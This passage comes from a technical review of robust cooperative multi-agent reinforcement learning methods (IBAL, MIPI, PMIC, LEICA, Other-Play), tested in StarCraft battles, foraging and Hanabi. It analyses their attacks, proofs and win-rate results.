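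On the map 8m, with one Marine in $G_1$ and seven in $G_2$, the attacker masked 35 of the Marine's 80 features. The features that describe the seven teammates scored highest. Masking sets features to zero, which SMAC also does for units that are dead or out of sight, so the teammates seem to be gone from the masked Marine's view. In SMAC, a designer could have found these features in the documentation without estimating mutual information. The scores would be more useful where nobody knows which inputs describe teammates.

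Scoring features one at a time can miss information that only appears in combination. Suppose Marines 2 and 3 each choose between two actions by tossing a coin, and one of Marine 1's readings shows whether they chose the same one. Neither action alone reveals anything about the reading, but the two together determine it. The proof that justifies the scores assumes that conditioning on more variables can't increase mutual information, but in this example it does. Lee and colleagues measured the error of the approximation on two small maps, 3m and 3s_vs_3z, and found it was close to zero.

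### Choosing the least informative action

The action attacker tries each action available to an agent in $G_1$ and picks the one with the smallest

$$D_{KL}\big(p(\mathbf a^{G_2}\mid a,\mathbf h_t)\,\|\,p(\mathbf a^{G_2}\mid\mathbf h_t)\big),$$

where a neural network predicts both distributions. In words, it picks the action that changes the prediction of $G_2$'s behaviour the least.

Suppose the network has learned that one Marine attacks the left enemy 45% of the time, attacks the right enemy 45% of the time and retreats 10% of the time. A second Marine attacks the same enemy as the first, or picks one at random if the first retreats. Attacking either enemy then has a divergence of $\ln2\approx0.693$ and retreating has a divergence of 0, so the attacker makes the first Marine retreat. In replays, Lee and colleagues saw their attacker make Marines retreat on 8m and drive away the Medivac,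 the unit that heals the others, on MMM. Attacks that minimised value often made units move back and forth instead, because QMIX's value estimates are unreliable for actions it rarely takes.

But the least informative action can also be harmless. Suppose there is only one enemy, and the first Marine attacks it 90% of the time and retreats 10% of the time, while the second Marine copies the first. Attacking then has a divergence of 0.105 and retreating has a divergence of 2.303, so the attacker would make the first Marine attack, which the Marine should do anyway.

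### The training loop

All the teams in the main experiments started from a QMIX policy with a million steps of normal training and trained for ten million more. With IBAL, training goes as follows:

1. At the start of each episode, the algorithm draws a number $k$ from 0 to $K$ at random and puts $k$ randomly chosen agents in $G_1$. $K$ is at most half the team.
2. At each step, the attacker masks each group's view of the other. The theory only requires hiding $G_2$ from $G_1$, but the algorithm applies the masks in both directions.
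3. The agents choose their actions from the masked observations.
4. With probability $P$, the attacker replaces the actions of the agents in $G_1$ with the least informative ones.
5. QMIX learns from the resulting games, and the networks that estimate mutual information learn from them too.
6. The algorithm draws $P$ from between $1/K$ and a ceiling. Whenever the team's average win rate is at least 80%, the ceiling rises by a tenth, up to a maximum of 1.

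Because the groups are random, the team trains on many different breakdowns. With $K=4$ on 8m, there are 162 possible non-empty groups, and one episode in five has no attack.

The three smaller maps, 3m, 3s_vs_3z and 2s3z, use $K=1$, so the minimum attack probability $1/K$ is 1 and the gradual increase has no effect. Half of the training episodes have no attack. In the other half, the attacker chooses one agent's action at every step. This is much more interference than ROMANCE's attackers are allowed under their limited budgets, or than Wolfpack causes with one or two short attacks per battle.

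### What the equivalence theorem guarantees

If an attacker turns a Marine's "attack" into a retreat one time in four, the team might as well be playing a different game in which attacking fails one time in four. Lee and colleagues prove the general version of this. For any fixed attackers on observations and actions, there is an ordinary Dec-POMDP in which every joint policy has the same value as it has under attack in the original problem. The new problem absorbs the false observations into its observation function and the changed actions into its dynamics and rewards. (The published formula for the dynamics uses the action the agent intended where it should use the one the attacker substituted, but the final step of the proof uses the right one.)

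The theorem lets a designer train with QMIX, MAPPO or any other algorithm for Dec-POMDPs without changing the algorithm. It doesn't guarantee that the algorithm will find a good policy, or that a policy able to cope with this attacker will cope with a different one. The same equivalence holds for an attacker that adds random noise, so the theorem is not a reason to prefer attacks on mutual information. The theorem also assumes a fixed attacker, while IBAL's attacker changes during training as its estimates and attack probability change.

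### Win rates under attack

The main experiments used six SMAC maps and five training runs per method. The random attack adds Gaussian noise to one agent's observation at each step, and 30% of the time it also forces one agent to take a random action. The gradient attack is FGSM with a step of 0.1 on one randomly chosen agent. The evolved attackers come from ROMANCE. Averaged over the six maps, the win rates were:

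| Defence | No attack | Random | Gradient | Evolved attackers | Wolfpack | Interaction-breaking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (QMIX) | 97% | 72% | 74% | 68% | 40% | 6% |
| Training on gradient attacks | 97% | 84% | 97% | 71% | 61% | 9% |
| ERNIE | 97% | 81% | 85% | 72% | 55% | 7% |
| ROMANCE | 98% | 83% | 84% | 89% | 64% | 14% |
| WALL | 98% | 85% | 89% | 92% | 92% | 14% |
| IBAL | 99% | 89% | 93% | 93% | 86% | 86% |

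IBAL did best against the random and evolved attacks, which it hadn't trained on, and its performance didn't drop when there was no attack. Training on gradient attacks still gave the best protection against gradient attacks. WALL gave the best protection against the Wolfpack attack, beating IBAL on four of the six maps, including by 13 points on 3m. WALL is unlikely to be a badly run baseline, since *Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, which introduced it, has the same first author as the IBAL paper.

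The last column makes the interaction-breaking attack look far more dangerous than the others, and Lee and colleagues conclude that broken interaction is a critical way for cooperation to fail. But on the three small maps, their attack also controls one unit for the whole battle and hides that unit and its teammates from each other. QMIX won 3.1% of its games under this attack on 2s3z. In Lin and colleagues' experiment on the same map, a QMIX team won 3.4% when one Stalker acted at random and every observation was correct. Much of the damage may therefore come from losing a unit for the whole battle, however the attacker chooses its actions.

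The defence also works with MAPPO. Under the interaction-breaking attack on 8m, MAPPO won 4.7% of its games without IBAL and 95.0% with it. The results on 3s_vs_3z and 2s3z were similar.

### Teams with a disabled unit

In another test, one or two randomly chosen units did nothing for the whole battle. They stayed on the map, where the enemy may waste shots on them, although Lee and colleagues describe such agents as entirely absent.

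| Map | Units disabled | QMIX | Best other defence | IBAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3m | 1 | 0% | 3.1% (ERNIE) | 25.0% |
| 3s_vs_3z | 1 | 5.2% | 55.4% (ROMANCE) | 93.5% |
| 2s3z | 1 | 0% | 8.3% (ROMANCE) | 81.7% |
| 8m | 1 | 13.3% | 25.4% (WALL) | 87.0% |
| 1c3s5z | 1 | 80.8% | 87.6% (ERNIE) | 99.0% |
| 1c3s5z | 2 | 35.4% | 50.0% (WALL) | 71.0% |
| MMM | 1 | 51.0% | 81.2% (training on random actions) | 92.7% |
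| MMM | 2 | 1.0% | 27.1% (WALL) | 58.1% |

No method could win with two disabled units on the four smaller maps.

The result on 2s3z helps separate the loss of one fighter from its effect on how the other four fight, which Lin and colleagues' comparison did not do. The QMIX team never won with one unit disabled, but the IBAL team won four games out of five. Four units can therefore usually win this battle, and the QMIX team lost mainly because its agents had never learned to fight without the fifth. On 3m, where two Marines have to beat three, even the IBAL team won only a quarter of its games, so the missing firepower probably matters more there.

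Replays from 8m show how the IBAL team adapted. By the tenth step, Marines with low health had fallen back while a healthier one held the front, and by the twentieth the survivors were concentrating fire on one enemy. When the Medivac was disabled on MMM, the team also protected its weaker units and sometimes killed the enemy's Medivac first. When the attacker drove the Medivac away instead of disabling it, wounded units followed it to be healed and then returned to the fight.

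IBAL's training is close to this test, especially on the small maps, where an agent that keeps retreating contributes about as little as a disabled one. ROMANCE and WALL train with shorter disruptions. IBAL's lead could therefore come more from practice with long absences than from mutual information. A team trained with a randomly disabled unit in some games would be a useful baseline, but the experiments don't include one.

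Lee and colleagues also started the team's units with less health. On 8m, IBAL won 92.3% of its games with 10% less health, 89.8% with 15% less and 20.0% with 20% less, while WALL won 66.7%, 70.8% and 1.7%. The sudden drop between 15% and 20% is probably because each Marine then dies one shot sooner. A Marine has 45 health points and loses 6 to each shot from another Marine, so it normally dies after eight shots. With 10% or 15% less health it dies after seven, and with 20% less after six. On 3m, IBAL and QMIX both won 1.7% of their games at the lowest health.

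### Zeros, noise and gradients

To test the masks, Lee and colleagues trained versions of IBAL that disturbed the same features in other ways:

| Disturbance in training | 8m | MMM |
|---|---|---|
| Set to zero | 88.4% | 88.7% |
| Gaussian noise | 78.1% | 71.9% |
| Gradient attack | 38.5% | 77.6% |

They describe these as win rates with one ally disabled. However, the first row matches IBAL's results against its own attack, while the full tables list its win rates with one ally disabled as 87.0% and 92.7%. If the test actually used the interaction-breaking attack, the first version had an advantage because it had trained on exactly the masks used in the test.

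Their explanation is that noise and gradient attacks don't fully break the interaction because they leave some information about teammates in the observation. It may also matter that zeros clearly indicate an absent teammate. An agent can learn a separate response to zeros, but it can't easily do so for readings that are present but wrong.

In other tests on 8m with one ally disabled, removing either the masks or the action attack caused a large drop in performance. Masking random features or keeping the attack probability at its minimum still improved on ordinary training but was worse than the full method.

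### Foraging and randomised battles

Lee and colleagues also tried IBAL on level-based foraging, in which agents collect food on a grid. Each agent and each food item has a level, and agents can collect an item only if the levels of the agents next to it add up to at least the item's level. In the SMACv2 battles, unit types and starting positions change between games.

| Task | QMIX, no attack | QMIX, interaction-breaking | IBAL, no attack | IBAL, interaction-breaking |
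|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging, 5 agents | 80.0% | 48.0% | 83.0% | 70.0% |
| Foraging, 10 agents | 97.0% | 56.0% | 96.0% | 95.0% |
| Foraging, 15 agents | 96.0% | 54.0% | 99.0% | 96.0% |
| SMACv2, Terran | 60.9% | 10.9% | 78.1% | 48.8% |
| SMACv2, Zerg | 45.3% | 11.3% | 51.6% | 33.1% |
| SMACv2, Protoss | 54.7% | 5.4% | 77.2% | 50.4% |

In SMACv2, IBAL also won more games than QMIX when neither was attacked. The random starting positions may sometimes put teammates out of sight, so training with hidden teammates could help there too.

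Random and gradient attacks did little damage in foraging. With ten agents, every method succeeded at least 89% of the time against both. In the Protoss battles, training on gradient attacks again did best against gradient attacks, with 70.3% compared with IBAL's 61.9%. These comparisons leave out ERNIE, ROMANCE and WALL, as well as value-minimising attacks and disabled units. The preprint and the copy on the project's website list different group sizes and masking budgets for some of these tasks but report identical results, so it is unclear which settings produced them.

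### Settings and training time

Lee and colleagues name two limitations of IBAL. The designer has to choose additional settings, such as the maximum group size $K$ and the masking budget $L$, and estimating mutual information takes extra computation. They say performance isn't overly sensitive to these settings within the ranges they recommend.

The group size $K$ and the masking budget can both be set too high. On 2s3z, $K=1$ worked best and larger groups made the attack too strong to learn from, while training on 8m still worked with groups of up to four. The best masking budget was eight features per hidden teammate on 2s3z and five on 8m. Lee and colleagues chose these values by testing teams with one unit disabled on the same two maps, and left the underlying QMIX settings at their defaults for every method. This tuning gives IBAL some advantage in the disabled-unit results on those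 maps, though it is unlikely to explain the difference between 81.7% and 8.3% on its own.

The computing time is moderate. Ten million steps took about 47 hours with QMIX, 51 with ERNIE, 56 with IBAL and 100 with either ROMANCE or WALL, averaged over four maps.

### Cutting dependence or discouraging it

IBAL teaches agents what to do when they lose track of their teammates, while MIR3 makes them depend less on what they know. Suppose that, in training similar to IBAL's, the signal in the earlier example is missing from half of the games. The best policy follows the signal when it is present, for a reward of 1, and otherwise takes the safe action for 0.6, averaging 0.8.

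MIR3's penalty discourages such a policy. The agent responds differently to each of three inputs, so the mutual information between input and action is 1.04 nats, compared with 0.693 for an agent that always has a signal and follows it. Once $\lambda$ exceeds about 0.19, this flexible policy scores lower on the penalised objective than always playing safe, which earns only 0.6.

However, the flexible policy helps only if the agent can tell that information is missing. If an attacker replaces the true signal with a false one, the agent still follows the false signal. IBAL's masks train agents to cope with lost information, but not with plausible false information. Its tests on false observations used only small random or gradient-based changes, not a learned attacker.

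The experiments don't show which approach works better. Lee and colleagues cite *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Mutual Information Regularization* but don't include MIR3 among their baselines, although it also works with QMIX. The separate results aren't comparable either, because the MIR3 experiments added units to the original maps and Lee and colleagues didn't, and because Lee and colleagues say only that their test attackers came from different random seeds than the training attackers.

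## When the team's make-up or the opponents change

IBAL's tests with disabled units in effect make a team smaller. A team can also grow, for instance when a warehouse operator buys more robots. Agents used to a certain number of teammates may then behave badly even though every sensor and motor works. Wang, Ye and Lu (2023), in *Mutual-Information Regularized Multi-Agent Policy Iteration*, try to prevent this with MIPI, a method that penalises agents for relying on information about the rest of the team.

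### Which information MIPI penalises

For each agent $i$, MIPI divides the state $s$ into $s_i^+$, which describes the agent itself, and $s_i^-$, which varies with the make-up of the team. The agents maximise

$$\mathbb E_\pi\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\Big(r_t-\alpha\sum_i\ln\frac{\pi_i(a_t^i\mid s_t)}{\pi_i(a_t^i\mid s_{i,t}^+)}\Big)\Big].$$

The denominator is a reference distribution that describes the agent's average behaviour given only its own condition. On average, the logarithm equals the conditional mutual information $I(a^i;s_i^-\mid s_i^+)$. An agent can therefore respond to its own health or position without penalty, whereas *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Mutual Information Regularization* penalises any use of the history.

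The penalised part of the state, $s_i^-$, covers more than "team information". Wang and colleagues include other agents, landmarks and obstacles in it, and together with the other part it makes up the whole state. By this definition, the penalty also discourages a Marine from reacting to its enemies' positions and health.

A game for two agents illustrates the idea. Each agent is of type A or B and chooses action 0 or 1. The agents train as the teams (A, B) and (B, A) and are tested as (B, B). If both choose 0, they earn 8 in every team. One other pair of actions earns 10, but that pair is different in each team, and the remaining pairs earn nothing. In the test, MIPI did better than the same algorithm with an entropy bonus or with no regulariser.

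However, the penalty is too small to make "both choose 0" the best policy in training. With two actions, an agent's mutual information can't exceed $\ln2$, so at the experiment's $\alpha=0.5$ the two agents' combined penalty is at most 0.69. Agents that adapt to each training team therefore score at least 9.31 after the penalty, compared with 8 for always choosing 0. MIPI's success in this game must come partly from its approximations, or from how the networks happen to respond to an unfamiliar team.

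### Updating the reference distribution

The reference distribution depends on which teams an agent expects to meet. To approximate it, MIPI randomly divides the units in a training game into subgroups and treats these as imaginary teams. It then alternates between two steps, a procedure known as the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm:

1. It averages the agent's policy over the imaginary teams to get a new reference distribution.
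2. It sets the policy to
$$\pi_i(a\mid s)\ \propto\ \pi_i(a\mid s_i^+)\,e^{Q_i(s,a)/\alpha},$$
so that actions become more likely if they score well or if the agent often takes them in other teams.

Suppose a Marine expects two kinds of team equally often. In the first, attacking scores 1 more than retreating, and in the second, retreating scores 0.2 more. With $\alpha=0.5$ and an even reference distribution, the Marine attacks 88% of the time in the first team and 40% in the second. The average, 64%, becomes the new reference. After four rounds, the number used in StarCraft, the Marine attacks 73% of the time in the second team, and with more rounds this approaches 100% because the small benefit of retreating doesn't justify treating the two teams differently.

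### What the convergence proof covers

Wang and colleagues prove that training converges to the optimal joint policy if the reference distribution never changes. They also assume that every agent sees the full state, that there are finitely many actions, and that the team's value is a weighted sum of the agents' scores:

$$Q_{tot}(s,\mathbf a)=\sum_i w_i(s)\,Q_i(s,a^i)+b(s).$$

The paper's matrix game violates the last assumption. With a weighted sum, the payoffs for "both 0" and "both 1" would have to add up to the same total as the payoffs for the two mixed pairs, but for the team (A, B) the totals are 8 and 10. The proof also treats every weight $w_i$ as 1 when it compares scores with penalties, although dividing each agent's $\alpha$ by its weight would fix this.

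In practice the reference distribution changes, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this breaks the convergence result. They still show that the two alternating steps converge for fixed action scores, with an error that shrinks in proportion to $1/M$, where $M$ is the number of rounds. This follows from a single-agent theorem in *Mutual-Information Regularization in Markov Decision Processes and Actor-Critic Learning* (2019).

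### Larger teams in StarCraft

The main experiments trained teams of three to five units against equally many enemies, then tested them with six to eight units on each side. SZ battles use two types of unit, and CSZ and MMM battles use three. REFIL, a value-based method that also trains on random subgroups, was the strongest baseline in the training battles and in the larger SZ battles. CollaQ, which limits how much nearby agents affect an agent's action scores, was the strongest in the larger CSZ and MMM battles. Over five training runs, the average win rates were:

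| Battle | Method | 3–5 units (training) | 6 units | 7 units | 8 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SZ | MIPI | 65.9% | 45.3% | 40.4% | 27.6% |
| | No penalty | 62.1% | 33.6% | 27.5% | 15.4% |
| | Team information removed | 54.6% | 42.9% | 38.9% | 22.1% |
| | REFIL | 67.4% | 44.1% | 35.2% | 23.6% |
| | CollaQ | 58.8% | 36.6% | 31.4% | 19.8% |
| CSZ | MIPI | 54.8% | 42.0% | 29.7% | 26.1% |
| | No penalty | 54.2% | 36.8% | 20.7% | 17.2% |
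| | Team information removed | 50.6% | 36.8% | 30.9% | 27.0% |
| | REFIL | 56.8% | 34.8% | 22.9% | 16.4% |
| | CollaQ | 45.9% | 36.2% | 26.7% | 23.1% |
| MMM | MIPI | 54.8% | 49.5% | 44.7% | 46.7% |
| | No penalty | 54.5% | 50.5% | 39.1% | 31.9% |
| | Team information removed | 39.6% | 43.2% | 38.3% | 31.5% |
| | REFIL | 60.5% | 43.7% | 32.9% | 22.4% |
| | CollaQ | 58.9% | 51.3% | 42.3% | 28.6% |

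The rows without a penalty are the fairest comparison because those teams otherwise use the same algorithm as MIPI. The penalty did not hurt performance in training, and it helped in eight of the nine larger battles. MIPI's win rate on SZ still fell by more than half from the training battles to those with eight units.

Removing the team information altogether worked surprisingly well, and on CSZ it did slightly better than MIPI with seven or eight units. A team that couldn't see its enemies should hardly ever win, so perhaps the removed part was narrower than the definition of $s_i^-$ implies, or the list of available attacks still showed which enemies were in range. On MMM, removing the information made the task harder to learn.

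Wang and colleagues also trained teams with an entropy bonus at the same $\alpha$, a comparison missing from the MIR3 experiments. These teams won only 10.5% of their training battles on SZ, 31.6% on CSZ and 26.5% on MMM. But the same $\alpha$ can affect entropy much more than mutual information, so a smaller bonus might have done better.

The range of useful penalties is narrow. The main MMM experiment used $\alpha=0.1$, but on SZ this value gave lower win rates than no penalty, both in training and in every larger battle. The results also depended on the hardware setup, as REFIL generalised better on MMM with a newer graphics driver and the same code. Wang and colleagues report that MIPI still outperformed the baselines on that setup after they lowered its $\alpha$.

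### Rewarding influence over other agents

Other methods reward mutual information, because agents often need to respond to one another. Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give agent $k$ a bonus for affecting what each other agent $j$ does:

$$c_t^k=\sum_{j\ne k}D_{KL}\big(p(a_t^j\mid a_t^k,s_t^j)\,\|\,p(a_t^j\mid s_t^j)\big).$$

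The second distribution averages over the actions that agent $k$ could have taken instead. On average, the bonus for each pair of agents equals the mutual information between their actions in a given state. In IBAL, the corresponding term is zero for agents that choose their actions simultaneously, each from its own history. Jaques and colleagues avoid this problem by letting the influencer act first and showing its action to the others. Later versions instead measure influence on the others' next actions.

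The influence bonus was tested in two games, Cleanup and Harvest, in which agents collect apples. Each agent has its own reward, rather than one shared with a team, and can gain by exploiting the others. In Cleanup, one agent trained with the bonus learned to move only when it was going after an apple. A second agent could therefore tell from this movement that there was an apple outside its own view. Across both games, agents with the bonus collected more reward than standard agents, which hardly learned to play Harvest.

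Jaques and colleagues warn that an agent may also influence others in uncooperative ways. In their experiments with a separate message channel, this was less of a concern because the listeners learned only from the game's reward and could ignore useless messages. The most influenced listeners tended to get more reward.

### PMIC and the wrong kind of coordination

Strong dependence between agents doesn't guarantee a good result. Li, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *PMIC*, show this with a game in which two agents can rescue three animals. The team's reward depends on both choices:

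| | Partner rescues A | Partner rescues B | Partner rescues C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rescue A | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| Rescue B | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| Rescue C | 0 | 6 | 5 |

If the partner chooses at random, C is the best choice, with an average reward of 3.67. Once the partner reliably chooses C, switching to B raises the reward from 5 to 6, and if both agents switch, the reward is 7. But if either agent then moves to A alone, the reward drops to −30. A bonus for coordination makes this worse if it also rewards coordinating on B.

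PMIC therefore keeps two sets of past episodes, one with high returns and one with the rest. It trains one estimator of the mutual information between the global state and the joint action on each set, and changes the reward to

$$r_t+\alpha I^{\text{good}}(s_t;\mathbf a_t)-\beta I^{\text{poor}}(s_t;\mathbf a_t).$$

The good episodes use MINE, an estimator that gives a lower bound, and the poor ones use CLUB. MIR3's faster version also uses CLUB to penalise the same kind of information, but in all episodes.

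Separate tests of the two terms support the explanation. When Li and colleagues trained the positive term only on episodes in which both agents rescued C, new agents learned to rescue C, and when they used episodes in which both rescued A, new agents quickly learned to rescue A. Adding the negative term to a team that had settled on a worse animal helped the team move away from that choice. Teams trained with PMIC also settled on the worse animals less often than teams trained with an early version of VM3-AC, a method from *A Variational Approach to Mutual Information-Based Coordination for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) that rewards mutual information between agents' actions.

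PMIC achieved higher reward than its baselines in particle worlds with up to 24 predators and in two robot-control tasks, and it outperformed its backbone algorithm in StarCraft. However, its performance depends on choosing $\alpha$ and $\beta$ well, and Li and colleagues do not prove that it converges.

### Why both signs can help

These methods measure different kinds of information and test their agents under different conditions:

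| Method | Information between | Effect on the reward | Main test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social influence | One agent's action and another's | Bonus | The agents that trained together |
| PMIC | Global state and joint action | Bonus in good episodes, penalty in poor ones | The team that trained together |
| MIR3 | Histories and joint action | Penalty | A hijacked teammate |
| MIPI | The rest of the team and one agent's action | Penalty | Larger teams |

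In a simplified version of the apple game, an apple is equally likely to be above or below the second agent, and only the first agent's movement shows which. The second agent earns 1 for going the right way and nothing otherwise. Guessing would find only half the apples, so the second agent has to react to its partner. With an information penalty of $\lambda=1$, its best policy follows the partner just 73% of the time and misses the rest of the apples. An influence bonus can help the agents discover the signal. Without one, the second agent has no reason to watch the first until its movements are informative, and the first gains nothing by making them informative until the second is watching.

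In Wang and colleagues' matrix game, the agents don't need to react to each other, because always choosing 0 earns a reward of 8 in every team. A bonus for information would encourage them to adapt to each training team instead, which earns 10 in those teams but may earn nothing in a new one.

The penalty therefore makes more sense when some action works well with any team and the designer expects the team to change. The bonus is useful when the agents have to learn to coordinate and their partners will stay the same. An agent that relies on its partner's signals would be easy to mislead if an attacker hijacked the partner, but Jaques and colleagues didn't test this. Wang and colleagues didn't include social influence or PMIC among their baselines, so there is no direct comparison of the penalty and the bonus on unfamiliar teams.

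### Learning to influence the opponents

A team can also fail because its opponents play differently from those in training. Kim, Byeon and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing Exogenous Variability in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, again reward influence, but this time over the enemy. Their method, LEICA, adds a bonus to MAPPO:

1. It divides the state into a direct part, which the team's current actions change immediately, and a response part, which depends mainly on the enemy at that step. In StarCraft, the direct part includes the allies' positions and the enemies' health, while the response part includes the enemies' positions and the allies' health. LEICA can find this division itself by predicting what would change if one agent acted differently.
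2. Each agent uses its history to infer what kind of opponent it faces. Two networks then predict the next values of the direct and response parts.
3. LEICA gives each feature of the direct part a weight. Early in training, the weight depends mainly on how strongly the feature affects the enemy's predicted response. Later, it depends more on how strongly the feature affects the team's expected return.
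4. An agent earns a bonus if its action changes the heavily weighted features by more than its policy would on average:

$$r_t^{\text{int},i}=\sum_j w_j\Big(|\Delta_j(a_t^i)|-\mathbb E_{a\sim\pi^i}|\Delta_j(a)|\Big),$$

where $\Delta_j(a)$ is the predicted change in feature $j$ after action $a$.

Because of the absolute values, a step towards the enemy earns the same bonus as an equal step away, so the agents still have to learn from the game's reward which direction is better. Subtracting the average also makes the expected bonus zero in every state. An agent therefore can't raise its expected future bonuses by steering the battle into particular states, and the bonus only affects its choice of action at the current step. This may explain why, on the medium-sized set of opponents, removing the subtraction reduced the win rate from 76.0% to 29.2% against familiar opponents and from 56.5%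 to 17.0% against new ones.

### Win rates against new opponents

Kim and colleagues used SMAX, a faster reimplementation of SMAC that makes it easy to change the enemy's script. They varied whether the enemies shoot, whom they attack, whether they keep the same target, and how they move and choose whom to approach. These choices give 63 scripts, which combine with three starting distances between the armies to make 189 opponents. The small set has three opponents for training and three for testing, the medium set has ten and five, and the large set has 30 and ten.

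They trained eight teams per method on each of five maps. The average win rates were:

| Opponents | Set | MAPPO | MAPPO with opponent inference | LEICA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seen in training | Small | 75.7% | 83.3% | 94.9% |
| | Medium | 53.7% | 56.4% | 76.1% |
| | Large | 53.5% | 53.6% | 63.5% |
| Unseen | Small | 66.5% | 75.2% | 89.4% |
| | Medium | 19.7% | 27.0% | 55.1% |
| | Large | 17.2% | 18.2% | 33.9% |

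Inferring the opponent's type from history helped MAPPO a little, but LEICA did much better. M3PPO, a version of M3DDPG built on PPO, trains against hostile changes to actions, but this didn't prepare teams for new opponents. It won 15.3% of its games against unseen opponents across the three sets, compared with 34.5% for MAPPO and 59.5% for LEICA.

Some unseen opponents differ little from the training ones. In the small set, one test opponent differs from a training opponent only in approaching a random unit instead of the closest one. In the medium and large sets, the unseen opponents seem harder. All of them shoot, whereas one of the ten medium training opponents and five of the 30 large ones never do. Three of the medium training opponents move at random, but none of the unseen ones does. Part of the drop in performance against unseen opponents may therefore occur because they are harder,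 not because they are unfamiliar. This doesn't affect the comparison between methods, since they all faced the same opponents.

Much of LEICA's gain may also come from something other than influencing the enemy. A version whose weights depended only on the team's expected return won 37.1% of its games against unseen opponents in the medium set. A version that used only the influence on the enemy won 40.2%, and combining the two did best. All these opponents follow fixed scripts, so they react to the battle but never learn to exploit the team.

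### Replacing the team's own actions

Kim and colleagues then replaced each ally's action with a random one at a fixed rate, using the medium set:

| Share of actions replaced | Seen: MAPPO | Seen: LEICA | Unseen: MAPPO | Unseen: LEICA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 52.2% | 60.4% | 18.4% | 32.0% |
| 20% | 39.6% | 50.0% | 2.7% | 12.0% |
| 40% | 29.4% | 30.1% | 0% | 0% |

Against unseen opponents, LEICA's lead falls from 13.6 points to 9.4 and then to zero at the highest rate, where neither method wins a game and the test can no longer measure a difference between them. Against familiar opponents, the lead grows from 8.2 points to 10.4 and then almost disappears, although both teams still win about 30% of their games.

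Against unseen opponents, LEICA's win rate was 35 points higher than MAPPO's when no actions were replaced. Replacing one action in ten removed more than half of that lead, because LEICA's win rate fell by 23 points while MAPPO's hardly changed. LEICA's advantage may depend on agents carrying out their chosen moves precisely.

However, a related test makes it harder to compare disturbed and undisturbed results. When Kim and colleagues randomised 10% of the enemy's actions instead, MAPPO won 27.8% of its games against familiar opponents, compared with 53.7% without the disturbance. Random actions should weaken the enemy, and MAPPO did win 95.6% of its games when 40% of the enemy's actions were random. Kim and colleagues don't explain the drop at 10%.

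## Partners from separate training runs in Hanabi

Cooperation can also fail without a fault or an adversary, when two capable agents have learned different conventions. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, measured this in two-player Hanabi. Agents trained with one standard method averaged 23.97 points out of 25 with the partners they had trained with (self-play), but only 2.52 with partners from separate runs of the same method (cross-play). The paper also proposed a way to close this gap.

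Hints in Hanabi are always true, but agents add private meanings to them in training, and these can conflict. In one of the mismatched pairs, an agent hinted a certain colour to tell its partner to discard its first card, but the partner took this as an instruction to play its second card. Such mistakes are serious because, under the usual rules, three misplayed cards end the game with a score of zero.

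### The lever game

Hu and colleagues explain the problem with a game in which two players each choose one of ten levers without communicating. They receive a reward only if they choose the same lever, and the reward is 1 for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the tenth.

Two agents that train together soon settle on one of the nine levers. If one agent happens to pull lever 3 slightly more often than the others, lever 3 is worth slightly more to its partner, so both agents pull it more often until they pull nothing else and earn 1 every time. Another pair might settle on lever 7. If two agents from different pairs have each settled on one of the nine at random, they match one time in nine and earn 0.11 on average.

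The 0.9 lever is the only one that a player can single out from the rules alone, so two strangers who both reason this way receive a reward of 0.9. Ordinary self-play does not favor this lever, because a pair that has agreed on any other lever receives a higher reward.

### The Other-Play objective

Other-Play trains an agent to do well with a partner that has the same policy except for arbitrary labels. A symmetry $\phi$ of a game relabels its states, observations and actions without changing its rules or rewards. The relabelled policy $\phi(\pi)$ takes the relabelled action after the relabelled history. If $\Phi$ is the set of all symmetries, the objective is

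$$J_{OP}(\pi)=\mathbb E_{\phi\sim\Phi}\big[J(\pi^1,\phi(\pi^2))\big],$$

where $J$ is the ordinary expected return and $\phi$ is drawn uniformly.

In the lever game, the symmetries shuffle the nine equal levers and leave the tenth alone. An agent that always pulls lever 3 then meets a partner that is equally likely to favour any of the nine, and it scores 1/9. An agent that pulls the 0.9 lever with probability $p$, and otherwise one of the nine, scores

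$$0.9p^2+\tfrac19(1-p)^2,$$

which is highest at $p=1$. In 30 training runs, Other-Play agents learned to pull this lever and earned 0.9 both in training and with strangers.

By the same formula, Other-Play selects the odd lever whenever it pays more than 1/9. If that lever paid 0.12, choosing it would be right for strangers, but partners who could have trained together would give up a payoff of 1 from agreeing on another lever.

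Hu and colleagues also prove that if one player uses Other-Play, the other can't do better with a different learning method, and that no other pair of methods with this property earns more. The proof assumes that the players can't use labels to coordinate. People often can, for instance by both choosing the first lever in the row.

### Shuffling the colours in Hanabi

Swapping the colours of the cards doesn't change Hanabi, and the five colours can be permuted in 120 ways (*Equivariant Networks for Zero-Shot Coordination*, 2022). At the start of each training game, Other-Play draws a separate permutation for each agent. A red card may look green to one agent and blue to the other, and the program translates their hints accordingly. A private rule such as "a blue hint means discard" no longer works, because the agents giving and receiving the hint see different colours.

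Hu and colleagues added Other-Play to the Simplified Action Decoder (SAD), which was then the strongest learning method in Hanabi self-play. They also tried an extra training task in which the agent predicts whether each of its cards is playable or safe to discard. They trained 12 agents with each method, three for each of four network designs.

| Method | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 |
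| SAD with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| SAD with the prediction task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| SAD with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

Other-Play raised cross-play scores while barely lowering self-play scores. The prediction task alone did slightly better, even though it doesn't involve symmetries. Hu and colleagues think it encourages agents to act on what they actually know about their cards. With Other-Play, agents with the simplest network design cooperated almost perfectly with one another, while agents with larger networks developed more varied strategies and scored lower.

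### Conventions that survive the shuffling

Some private conventions don't depend on specific colours. One agent trained with Other-Play used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card". This rule stays the same under all 120 permutations of the colours, so the training never penalises it, but a partner from a separate training run can't guess it.

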